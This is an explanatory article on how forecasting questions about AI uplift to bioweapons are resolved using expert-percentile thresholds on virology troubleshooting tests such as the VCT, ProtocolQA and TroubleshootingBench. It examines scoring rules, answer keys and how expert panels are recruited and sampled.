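# Expert-percentile thresholds on virology troubleshooting tests as criteria for resolving forecasts of AI uplift

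## What the criterion says and why forecasters use it

A forecasting question names a future event and a deadline, and asks people how probable the event is. Its resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether the question ends YES or NO. Some forecasting questions concern the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will help someone make a biological weapon, and some of those turn on an exam. They end YES once an AI model does better than a given share of expert virologists at protocol troubleshooting, which means working out why a laboratory procedure failed and what to do next. In general form the criterion reads:

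*Model M outscores at least X% of panel P on test T by date D.*

The worry behind such questions is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The internet is the baseline because anyone planning harm already has a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, describes a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues in which three small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. No group worked without a model, so the study could not show what the models had added. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, then randomly assigned 45 participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a model, and scored their attack plans. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher.

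### Why forecasters do not wait for an attack

The most direct question would be whether an attack will happen, and forecasting sites have carried such questions. But a question like this resolves YES only after the harm that the forecast should have helped prevent.

The rarity of biological attacks also creates a statistical problem. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) puts the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if future AI systems give strong help with both laboratory work and attack planning. A hundred years without such an epidemic would favour the lower estimate over the higher by only about 2.4 to 1. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of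 rare events against the past yields little signal.

Forecasters therefore look for proxy questions that resolve sooner. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks how many new researchers with advanced skills are entering virology, and what resources are available to biotechnology start-ups, to estimate how many people could cause a pandemic. Other questions resolve based on an AI company's declaration. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, quotes one on whether Anthropic will announce before the end of 2025 that one of its systems "is ASL-3". ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's tier for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

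That question shows what can go wrong when a company's statement decides how a forecast resolves. Anthropic had already activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out the risk (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The blog post still quoted a probability of only 37%, presumably because forecasters doubted that a precaution would count as an announcement.

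A test score leaves less to the company's judgement. Evaluators can give every model the same questions, so scores can be compared across companies and years. Ho and Berg, who write for the research organisation Epoch AI, say that no other kind of evaluation makes comparison so easy.

### Why the test is about troubleshooting

The choice of subject comes from an argument about weapons that predates language models. Much of what laboratory scientists know is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or by working beside someone and cannot easily write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argued that public fears about home-made pathogens focused on materials and published gene sequences and overlooked tacit knowledge.

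Much of the historical case came from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success, and that management and the organisation of work could hold a programme back. Her later essay *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but production there still took five years and succeeded only after scientists from the original institute came to work alongside the factory's staff.

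The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, whom Jefferson and colleagues quote, also ranked the need for tacit knowledge among the most important obstacles to producing biological weapons. But they did not expect this barrier to last, and in 2009 they described synthetic biology as a well-funded assault on that need. People who disagreed about the danger could thus agree that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle.

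Good advice might get someone past an obstacle when they are troubleshooting. Protocols often need adjusting before they work in a new laboratory, experiments fail for unclear reasons, and researchers who are stuck show their results to colleagues. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention group that helped build the best-known test, writes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that exam-style questions miss this part of the work. The relevant knowledge resides "in lab meetings and hallway conversations", and the group wanted to know whether language models had learned it anyway. Righetti lists laboratory skill, including troubleshooting, as one of three technical hurdles for a lone attacker, but rates the evidence for its difficulty as limited.

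Older biology tests suit the purpose less well. Ho and Berg discuss one in which the model must find errors planted in public protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They think another is much like a science quiz. They judge SecureBio's test substantially more informative than either because it directly measures practical virology knowledge.

However, a written test cannot measure knowledge that cannot be put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: what people could spell out but have not, bodily skill that each person must learn by doing, and what only a working team holds. A written question can draw on the first kind but hardly on the other two. Ouagrham-Gormley presses this objection and adds that a user without training cannot tell whether the advice is correct. Ho and Berg think sceptics overstate the importance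 of bodily skill at least somewhat, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other bottlenecks. In their view, a high score should still change the minds of people who thought tacit knowledge in general was the barrier. That seems fair, as long as the forecaster remembers that the test mainly covers tacit knowledge that can be put into words.

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), along with the scores of a panel of expert virologists who had answered questions within their declared specialties. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions. This percentage is the model's expert percentile. People writing forecasting questions could then cite a specific test and panel instead of relying on a phrase such as "expert-level troubleshooting".

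### What each letter leaves open

Suppose a question reads: "An OpenAI model will outscore at least 90% of expert virologists on the VCT by 31 December 2025." The wording leaves several points undecided, though most readers would resolve it YES based on the April result.

M is the model, and one product name can cover several systems. The public version may refuse questions about viruses that the same model answers once its developer removes the safeguards. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and number of attempts testers use to get a model's best performance. One of the questions quoted in *AI and Biological Risk* specifies OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" rating, meaning the rating before safeguards, but the example above doesn't specify whether the model has safeguards.

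P is the panel, whose "expert virologists" might be doctoral students or heads of laboratories, working alone or together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey on epidemic risk that used a demanding version of the criterion, in which the AI had to equal the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most participants did not expect this before 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 could already do it.

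The number X is less precise than it looks. In a panel of 20 people, each person is worth five percentage points, and "at least 90%" means 18 of them. Ties also need a rule. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its own condition in one place as AI "matching" the top team and in another as AI outperforming it, and a tie would satisfy only the first wording. Accounts of the same published result can also differ. SecureBio writes that o3 outscored 94% of the experts, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published in the week of the release, places it in the 95th percentile. If X were 95, the resolution would depend on which account the resolver read.

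The test, T, also changes. The VCT of April 2025 had 322 questions, most with an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, refers to a version with 279 questions, leaves out the 172 that need images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete test. If a forecasting question names only "the VCT", it is unclear whether such a score counts.

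D might be the deadline for a company to release the model or for someone to publish the score. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, but the result became public only in April 2025. A question on whether any model would outscore half the panel by the end of 2024 therefore resolves YES if D applies to the release and NO if it applies to the publication.

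### Outscoring experts, helping people, helping attackers

Even when careful wording closes all these gaps, readers may still be unsure what a YES means, because three claims are easy to confuse: that the model scores higher than experts, that it helps people do laboratory work, and that it helps attackers. The criterion measures only the score. SecureBio states that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", since every technique in it is a standard method that researchers use for beneficial work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise distinguishes between virology knowledge and the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

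The commentary in AI Frontiers treats the percentiles as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, and concludes that widely available AI can make work with viruses easier for anyone, "including those trying to do harm". That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the percentiles.

Uplift is how much a model helps people, and measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe such a trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt a set of molecular biology tasks. Of those with the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically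 significant, and if the two groups were about equal in size, it amounts to roughly four people against five. For tasks done at a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models enabled people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the task, and an exam that the model takes by itself cannot replace either kind of study.

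The VCT gives the test-taker a well-described problem, which a novice may lack. SecureBio concedes that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner get far enough to become stuck, which is where the test begins. That is plausible, but only a trial with real beginners can check it.

How much an AI system helps attackers depends on more than laboratory skill. Righetti estimates epidemic risk from six quantities. One is the share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory. The others include how many would try, how many the authorities would catch or stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. An AI system could also affect some of these, for instance by helping with planning, but a troubleshooting score does not measure them.

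Forecasters can still learn something from the score, but more from a low one than a high one. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on tests of this kind probably adds very little risk, while good results are "highly ambiguous". A NO resolution would therefore be reassuring, but o3's score on the VCT, measured against the April 2025 panel, had already ruled it out for every threshold up to 94%.

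## How a virology troubleshooting test is built and scored

The 94% in the April 2025 result is based on a comparison of scores on one test, so its meaning depends on how SecureBio chose the questions and marked the answers. Other laboratory troubleshooting tests are built and marked differently, and the same model can beat the experts on one test and score below them on another.

### From 500 submissions to 322 questions

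SecureBio asked virologists for problems from their own laboratory work. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six. SecureBio reports 68 contributors and more than 500 submissions. AI Frontiers mentions 57 virologists, perhaps because some contributors had no question in the final test.

Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio also had non-experts try to answer the questions by searching the web, and removed any question they answered correctly. These steps eliminated more than a third of the submissions. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

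The web-search check matters for uplift forecasts because it removes questions for which anyone could already get help without AI. Useful details for the remaining questions may still be on the web, in a patent or an old forum thread that a non-expert would never find but a language model may have seen in training.

SecureBio also excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology, which virologists need but which are not specific to viruses, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test therefore covers virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but its scores give no direct evidence of performance on the most dangerous material.

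Two sister tests cover related areas. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 on work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe both as non-public in SecureBio's *2025 in Review*.

The VCT has changed since 2025. The July 2026 release, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses, has fewer questions in total but 107 text-only ones, six more than the original had, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten questions as well as deleting some. OpenAI reports results on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio.

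### Credit only for a perfect answer

Test-takers can answer VCT questions in their own words, but the comparison with experts uses a multiple-response format. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must mark every true one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* explains that experts and models answered in the same format.

Suppose a question has six statements, and the answer key, the list of answers that count as correct, contains the first, third and sixth. Marking exactly those three earns the point. Marking only the first and third earns nothing, and so does marking all three plus the fourth. The *Beam* report writes the rule as

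$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of statements that are true for question $i$ according to the answer key, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the test-taker marked. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Blind guessing almost never works under this rule. A guesser makes a yes-or-no choice about each statement, so a question with $n$ statements has $2^n$ possible answers, only one of which is right. The chance of guessing it is 1 in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten. If the test contained equal numbers of questions of each length from four to ten, a guesser would average about 1.8%, or roughly six questions out of 322. The experts' average of 22.1% on the VCT is about twelve times that rate, although it would be below the 25% expected from guessing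 on an exam with four options and one right answer per question.

The rule also pulls down the scores of people who know a good deal. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then $p^n$, which shrinks quickly as the list grows:

| Statements in the question | Blind guess | Right on 80% of statements | Right on 90% of statements |
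|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

With seven statements per question, someone who is right about 80% of statements would score 21%, close to the experts' average of 22.1%. On the same assumptions, the experts' average corresponds to being right about 81% of statements, and o3's score of 43.8% to being right about 89%. A difference of eight percentage points in accuracy on single statements therefore roughly doubles the test score.

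These figures are only illustrative, because real judgements are not independent. Someone who misreads the experiment will probably get several statements wrong at once. When mistakes cluster, the same accuracy on single statements produces more perfect answers, so the true figures are probably somewhat below 81% and 89%.

The same rule applies to models, so it cannot by itself explain why o3 scored higher. But an expert who overlooks one minor true statement gets no credit, even if their advice would have rescued the experiment, so 22.1% is not the share of laboratory problems that a virologist can solve.

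Scores also depend on how software extracts the answers and how refusals are counted. Beam's developer, Reflection, found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring. On the VCT, it counted refusals and responses that ended before giving an answer as wrong. A model can therefore score low because of its formatting or safeguards, even if it can solve the problem.

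### What the answer key contains

The answer key for each question records how a few virologists agreed the problem should be solved. This is a reasonable standard for judging whether an answer matches what an experienced colleague would advise, but the virologists could agree on a wrong answer.

SecureBio infers from the experts' low scores that, if the answer key is a consensus, individual virologists are worse than it expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. It finds leading models surprisingly good at this. SecureBio thinks the models have combined scattered knowledge from papers, online forums and patents, and that their scores reflect "the wisdom of the crowd".

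Another explanation is that the models reason better about experiments. If so, they should do well on both familiar techniques and unusual problems that little has been written about, whereas models that have absorbed what virologists generally say should do well on the familiar techniques but worse on the unusual problems.

The timing of the results favours SecureBio's interpretation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert before autumn 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Long reasoning therefore cannot explain why models first overtook the median expert. Later reasoning models, including o3, scored higher still, but they also differed from earlier models in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reasoning.

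Another OpenAI test offers a rough check because its human baseline combines the answers of a group of experts. OpenAI built this multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The human baseline of 80% is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, according to the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). GPT-5.5 scored below this baseline when refusals were left out, according to its system card, the testing and safety document OpenAI released with the model in April 2026. The more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%.

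If models beat individual experts by pooling what many people know, their lead should shrink against a pooled human answer, and here it nearly disappears. But these questions differ from the VCT's, so the comparison is only suggestive. On the VCT itself, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 could match the best of five teams of virologists, so pooling a few experts' knowledge was not enough to beat it.

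Some evidence points towards better reasoning. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test requires free-form answers to 96 difficult questions, so the model has no list of statements to choose from. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2%. It did better than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their field. However, the test relies heavily on rare knowledge, so a model with a very good memory could also do well.

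SecureBio's staff also described to the model the samples and aim of a research project whose follow-up study was unpublished. The model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched what the researchers had done. It presumably had not read the study, so this looks more like reasoning than recall. But the researchers may have taken the steps most people in the field would take, in which case a good sense of the consensus would be enough to produce the same plan.

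SecureBio's reading seems right for the first models that passed the median expert, while the newest ones may be doing both. Distinguishing the two would require questions where experiments have shown the consensus to be wrong. The VCT can't do this with its current answer key, because a model that reasoned its way to the better answer would lose points. SecureBio has already noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagree with the key. The distinction may matter less to someone stuck on a laboratory problem, since virologists in that position ask several colleagues and would welcome the consensus.

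### ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench

A forecasting question about "protocol troubleshooting" could use any of several tests besides the VCT. These tests differ in their questions and in what their human reference scores represent.

| Test | Questions | What the test-taker does | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, April 2025 | 322 | Marks all true statements among 4 to 10 | 22.1%, average expert |
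| ProtocolQA | At least 108 | Picks one option | 79%, experts |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Writes a short answer | 54%, under two different labels |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Writes a short answer | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | Finds an error planted in a protocol | 38.4%, experts |

ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. The question writers introduced errors into published protocols by changing or omitting steps, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes. The test-taker is given the result of following the faulty protocol and must say which change would fix the protocol.

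Experts score 79% on the multiple-choice version, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and AI Frontiers reports 78% for o3. OpenAI made the task harder by converting 108 of the questions to short-answer format. It reports a human baseline of 54% on these, from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The two baselines come from different groups, so the format alone may not explain the drop from 79% to 54%, but the drop shows that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

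OpenAI's description of the 54% has changed. The 2025 paper calls it the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert, which is the score that about four in five individual experts fall below. The GPT-5.5 system card calls it the "consensus expert baseline". If "consensus" has the same meaning as in the Gryphon test, the 54% comes from pooling the experts' answers and does not show what share of them a model has outscored. A forecaster can use the number to judge whether a model beats 80% of experts only if the first description is correct.

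The VCT's 22.1% has a milder version of the same problem, because SecureBio calls it the experts' average while OpenAI calls it the median. A few very high scorers can pull an average well above the median, so a model can outscore half the panel without reaching the average.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test knowledge that a model could not have learned from published protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result. Independent experts reviewed the questions.

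Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for models. The figure was the same in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in the GPT-5.5 card the following spring. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so a model just above 36.4% may have outscored only nine of them, or 75%.

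The word "indicative" also leaves OpenAI room for judgement. The company treats GPT-5.5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which it applies extra safeguards, even though the model falls short of the expert baseline on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. A forecasting question that depends on OpenAI's classification can therefore resolve differently from one that depends on a test score. Scores are also becoming harder to treat as single numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results against how much reasoning the model does, so question writers may have to specify which point on the curve counts.

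### How the choice of test decides the answer

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether GPT-5.5 outscores at least 80% of experts at protocol troubleshooting. It would resolve YES on the VCT, where the pre-release version that SecureBio tested scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who took the test. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored below 54%, so the question would resolve NO if 54% is the 80th-percentile expert score, as reported in the 2025 paper.

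The two results come from slightly different versions of the model, and SecureBio ran its test with biological content filters switched off. These differences are unlikely to explain the split, because SecureBio saw no refusals on the VCT and the human scores differ far more between the two tests than two versions of one model are likely to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, reportedly scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, ten points below the human baseline. The same percentage on the VCT put o3 ahead of 94% of the experts.

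Two differences between the tests probably explain much of this. ProtocolQA requires a written correction, whereas on the VCT the model judges statements already written. OpenAI calls the errors in ProtocolQA "egregious", and they occur in common protocols, so trained scientists should find many of them. The VCT's problems come from specialised work in which each laboratory has its own experience, and any departure from the answer key loses credit. Experts therefore score much lower on the VCT, and even a model with modest results can match them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, describes its model as roughly on par with the human baseline on the VCT, although the model did no better than other open-source models.

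No single test suits every forecast. The VCT is more relevant to pandemic concerns because it deals with viruses. ProtocolQA Open-Ended better matches the situation of someone who must work out what to change without a list of possible answers, although that person might be working with bacteria or DNA rather than viruses. TroubleshootingBench combines written answers with unpublished procedures, but OpenAI made it for its own evaluations, so a forecast about another company's model might never have a score to resolve it. SecureBio's tests are more practical in this respect because, according to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited them in model cards or risk frameworks.

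Newer tests will add more options. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces ProtocolQA2, which uses longer and more complex protocols and sometimes requires the model to find the error in a document such as a PDF. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) turns changes that scientists made to published protocols into 149 open-ended tasks. Its graders use weighted lists of points that a good answer should cover, so an incomplete answer can presumably earn some credit. That would avoid the VCT's all-or-nothing rule, but a question about expert percentiles would also need answers from a panel of experts, graded against the same lists.

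## Recruiting and sampling the expert panel

An expert percentile ranks a model against an expert baseline, which is the scores of a recruited panel on the same test. The percentile therefore depends on who is recruited and how they are tested, as well as on the model. Inexperienced experts or a tight time limit raise the model's percentile, while good reference material for the experts lowers it.

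### Who counts as an expert

The people recruited to write VCT questions needed at least one year of graduate research experience and averaged just under six. SecureBio mentions no separate requirement for those who took the baseline test, so the same one presumably applied. Biology doctorates often take five or six years, so the average recruit would have been near the end of one, but a second-year student would also have qualified.

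The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* makes these virologists sound more senior by crediting the questions to "PhD-level virologists", which many readers will take to mean people who already have the degree. The technology news site eWeek describes the test-takers as scientists who have a doctorate in virology or are working on one, which is closer to the entry rule.

A junior panel probably raises the model's percentile, since people with less experience should know less. The effect may be small, though, because doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the daily bench work, and some laboratory heads stopped doing experiments years ago. In SecureBio's account, a virologist recalls taking failed experiments to colleagues who had used a technique for anywhere from two to twenty years, some of them still doctoral students. Comparing panelists' scores by years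 of experience would show how much seniority matters on this test.

### Finding volunteers

SecureBio found many of its participants by email, but it was hard to explain the project to strangers that way. Talking to dozens of virologists at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology worked well, and many of them took part afterwards.

Both methods produce volunteers, who may differ from the people who decline. If the most sought-after specialists were too busy to take part, the panel's scores would be lower and the model's percentile higher. People who agree to sit a hard test may also be unusually confident in their skills, and if that confidence is justified, the panel's scores would be higher and the model's percentile lower. Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to have been the main attraction, because when SecureBio later asked some participants whether they used language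 models in their work, all of them said no.

Recruiting at an American conference probably also made the panel mostly American. Laboratories differ in their habits and suppliers, so virologists elsewhere might solve some problems differently. But the people who set the answer key were recruited the same way, so panel members may have agreed with it more often than outsiders would. That would raise the experts' scores and lower the model's percentile.

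Volunteer panels are normal in this kind of research, and good reporting makes them easier to interpret. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded 31, for reasons that included failing both attention checks and admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 averaged 10.1 years of experience and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 43 faculty or academic staff. This breakdown lets readers who would not count students as experts see how many were included.

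### How many people sat the baseline

The counts of 68 and 57 virologists both refer to contributors to the test, not to the experts who took it. The summaries by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety omit the number of experts who took it.

The published percentiles allow an estimate of the panel's size. Together, SecureBio and AI Frontiers report models that outscored 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the panel. If each figure is a simple share of the experts, rounded to the nearest whole per cent, the smallest panel that could produce all six has 36 members, and the next smallest has 64.

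A panel of 36 would also explain why AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile. Outscoring 34 of 36 experts means beating 94.4% of them, which rounds to 94%, or to 95% if rounded up. AI Frontiers' other figures also fit a panel of 36 if its writers always rounded up, but they do not fit a panel of 64. So 36 is the best guess, though it would be wrong if SecureBio counted ties as half a win. In a panel of that size, each expert accounts for almost three percentage points, so the percentiles have a sizeable margin of error.

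Some of the experts who took the test had probably also written questions for it. According to AI Frontiers, the experts received questions that they had not helped to write or review, which would have been an unnecessary precaution if the two groups had been entirely separate. Question writers would still know the style of the test and what reviewers expected, which might raise their scores a little.

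In *SciPredict*, a test in which participants predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) avoided the overlap by recruiting one group of scientists to write the questions and another to answer them. This design is cleaner but requires more experts, who may be hard to find in a field as small as virology. Writing the SciPredict questions alone took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

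### Matching questions to specialties

Virologists specialise in particular viruses and techniques, and few could answer questions on all of them. SecureBio therefore gave each expert only the questions within their declared specialties, because it wanted to test people on methods "they consider among their top competencies".

Matching questions to each expert's specialty favours the experts, because random questions would have taken most of them into unfamiliar areas and lowered their scores. This is the best reply to the complaint that the baseline is too low. To outscore most of the panel, a model has to do well across many specialties, against people answering questions in areas they chose. Bryce Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, accordingly describes the standard as the median virologist in a "narrow area of expertise".

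It also makes the average scores harder to compare. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter compares o3's 43.8% with the experts' 22.1%, but o3 answered the whole test and each expert answered only part of it. The same mismatch affects the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio's related test on dangerous pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models, which scored between 48.3% and 61%, with an expert average of 31%, and notes that each expert answered only a subset of the questions. The expert percentile avoids this problem because it compares the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered.

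The experts declared their own specialties, and SecureBio does not report checking them. An expert might have listed a method they had used only briefly years ago, or a broad specialty that includes techniques they had never tried. Either would lower the experts' scores and raise the model's percentile.

Some evidence suggests that scientists judge their own knowledge well. In SciPredict, human experts correctly predicted about 5% of the outcomes they considered hardly predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of those they considered highly predictable. But Sehwag and colleagues had the experts rate each question after reading it, and declaring a specialty in advance is a much rougher judgement.

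Expert scores on SecureBio's other tests also suggest that familiarity matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that experts averaged 22.2% on the VCT but 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods. The routine questions may be easier, but if experts do better on methods they use every week, a panel matched by technique as well as field might have scored above 22%.

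### Time, reference material and pay

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. That is long enough to read the problem and look something up, but a researcher in a laboratory may think about a failed experiment for days. More time would probably have raised the experts' scores, so the limit probably raises the model's percentile.

It is hard to say how much more time would have raised the experts' scores. The novices in the same uplift study had up to an hour and a half per question, three to six times as long as the experts. Those without AI averaged 5.1% on the VCT, and across the study's tests their answers barely improved over time, so the extra time did not make up for their lack of background knowledge. Experts might use extra time better, since they know which papers and manuals to look for. The difference in time also complicates one of the study's main results, that novices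 with AI outscored experts on the VCT by 27.7% to 22.2%.

During the test, experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The models apparently had no internet access, since the study describes a plain setup in which each model received the question with no worked examples, so the comparison again favours the experts.

A human baseline has to ban AI, but the ban is hard to enforce now that search engines display AI-written answers. The study's organisers told novices in the group without AI to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. An expert who accidentally read an AI-written answer would probably have scored higher, which would lower the model's percentile.

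The ban on consulting colleagues matters more, because virologists normally ask for help. It also lowers experts' scores more on this test than it might on another, because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. An expert who consulted two or three colleagues would be repeating, on a small scale, the process that produced the key.

The ban is defensible because the model also works alone, and a lone attacker would have no virologists willing to help. It therefore works well for testing whether a model knows more than an individual expert, but less well for testing whether a model gives better advice than a working laboratory.

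Pay affects how hard people try, but in its account SecureBio does not say what the panel earned or whether good answers earned a bonus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* lists $28 an hour for "non-coding experts", but the organisers appear to have paid that rate to their own participants, who had degrees in subjects such as English and psychology, not to the virologists.

Weak incentives would lower the experts' scores, and the VCT's scoring rule amplifies this effect. With seven independently judged statements, a bonus that raised an expert's accuracy on each from 81% to 85% would raise the test score from about 23% to 32%. But bonuses also give people a reason to cheat. The study's organisers paid most of the participants on written tasks by the hour, with no reward for performance, and argued that this gave them little reason to use AI secretly.

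### One expert, a team or the best expert

SecureBio tested individuals, but other researchers have used "human performance" to mean the combined answers of a group. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises the human baselines of popular tests of language understanding, including SuperGLUE. For some SuperGLUE tasks, the "human" score was calculated from the majority answers of five annotators on a random set of 100 examples. A model that scores below such a baseline might still beat each of the five annotators individually.

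Pooling answers can make a large difference under the VCT's scoring rule. Suppose three virologists each judge 80% of statements correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Each alone would score 21% on questions with seven statements. If they went with the majority on every statement, they would judge about 90% of statements correctly and score 46%, slightly more than o3's 43.8% on the whole test. Five such virologists would score 66%.

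Real teams will gain less, because people with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, and o3 matched the best of five real teams. Still, the calculation shows that using a team baseline could move a model from well above the human score to below it, even if the model stayed the same.

Beating the average expert is also very different from beating the best one. o3 outscored 94% of the panel, which leaves a few experts it did not beat, probably two if the panel had 36 members. Beating every expert becomes harder as the panel grows, because each new member might outscore all the others, while the average score does not tend to rise. A question writer who wants the strictest standard therefore needs to fix the panel's size as well.

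The choice of expert comparison should depend on the forecast. For a lone attacker, one expert willing to give advice is a natural comparison, and the median panel member is a reasonable stand-in for that expert. A well-staffed weapons programme already has teams, so a model that beats individual experts might add little to it.

### Why 94% describes the panel

These choices would matter little if the panel were a random sample of a clearly defined profession. To get such a sample, the evaluators would need to draw names at random from a list of virologists, such as the members of several national societies, and report how many agreed to take part. SecureBio did not recruit this way, so its result means only that o3 outscored 94% of the people who volunteered and took the test.

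Public accounts often omit that qualification. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter presents the 94% as a share of "virologists" and writes that most leading models have "surpassed human experts" in specialised virology knowledge. eWeek writes that models surpassed most human virologists. These statements may be true, but they assume that the panel resembles the profession.

The panel's mix of experience can by itself change how a question resolves. Suppose a model outscores 98% of early-career virologists and 80% of more experienced ones. Its percentile is 93.5 on a panel that is three-quarters early-career, but 89 across a profession split evenly between the two groups. A question with a threshold of 90% would therefore resolve YES if judged against the panel and NO if judged against the profession.

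*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023), a guide for psychologists who study language models, advises researchers to specify which human population serves as the reference. For a forecasting question, that means writing "the experts in SecureBio's April 2025 baseline" instead of "expert virologists".

### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

Standards for reporting human baselines have become stricter. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring system for AI tests, gives a test 15 points if its makers report human performance and explain how they measured it, and 10 if they only report it. Its criteria also cover whether the people were average or expert, but not how many there were or how much they were paid.

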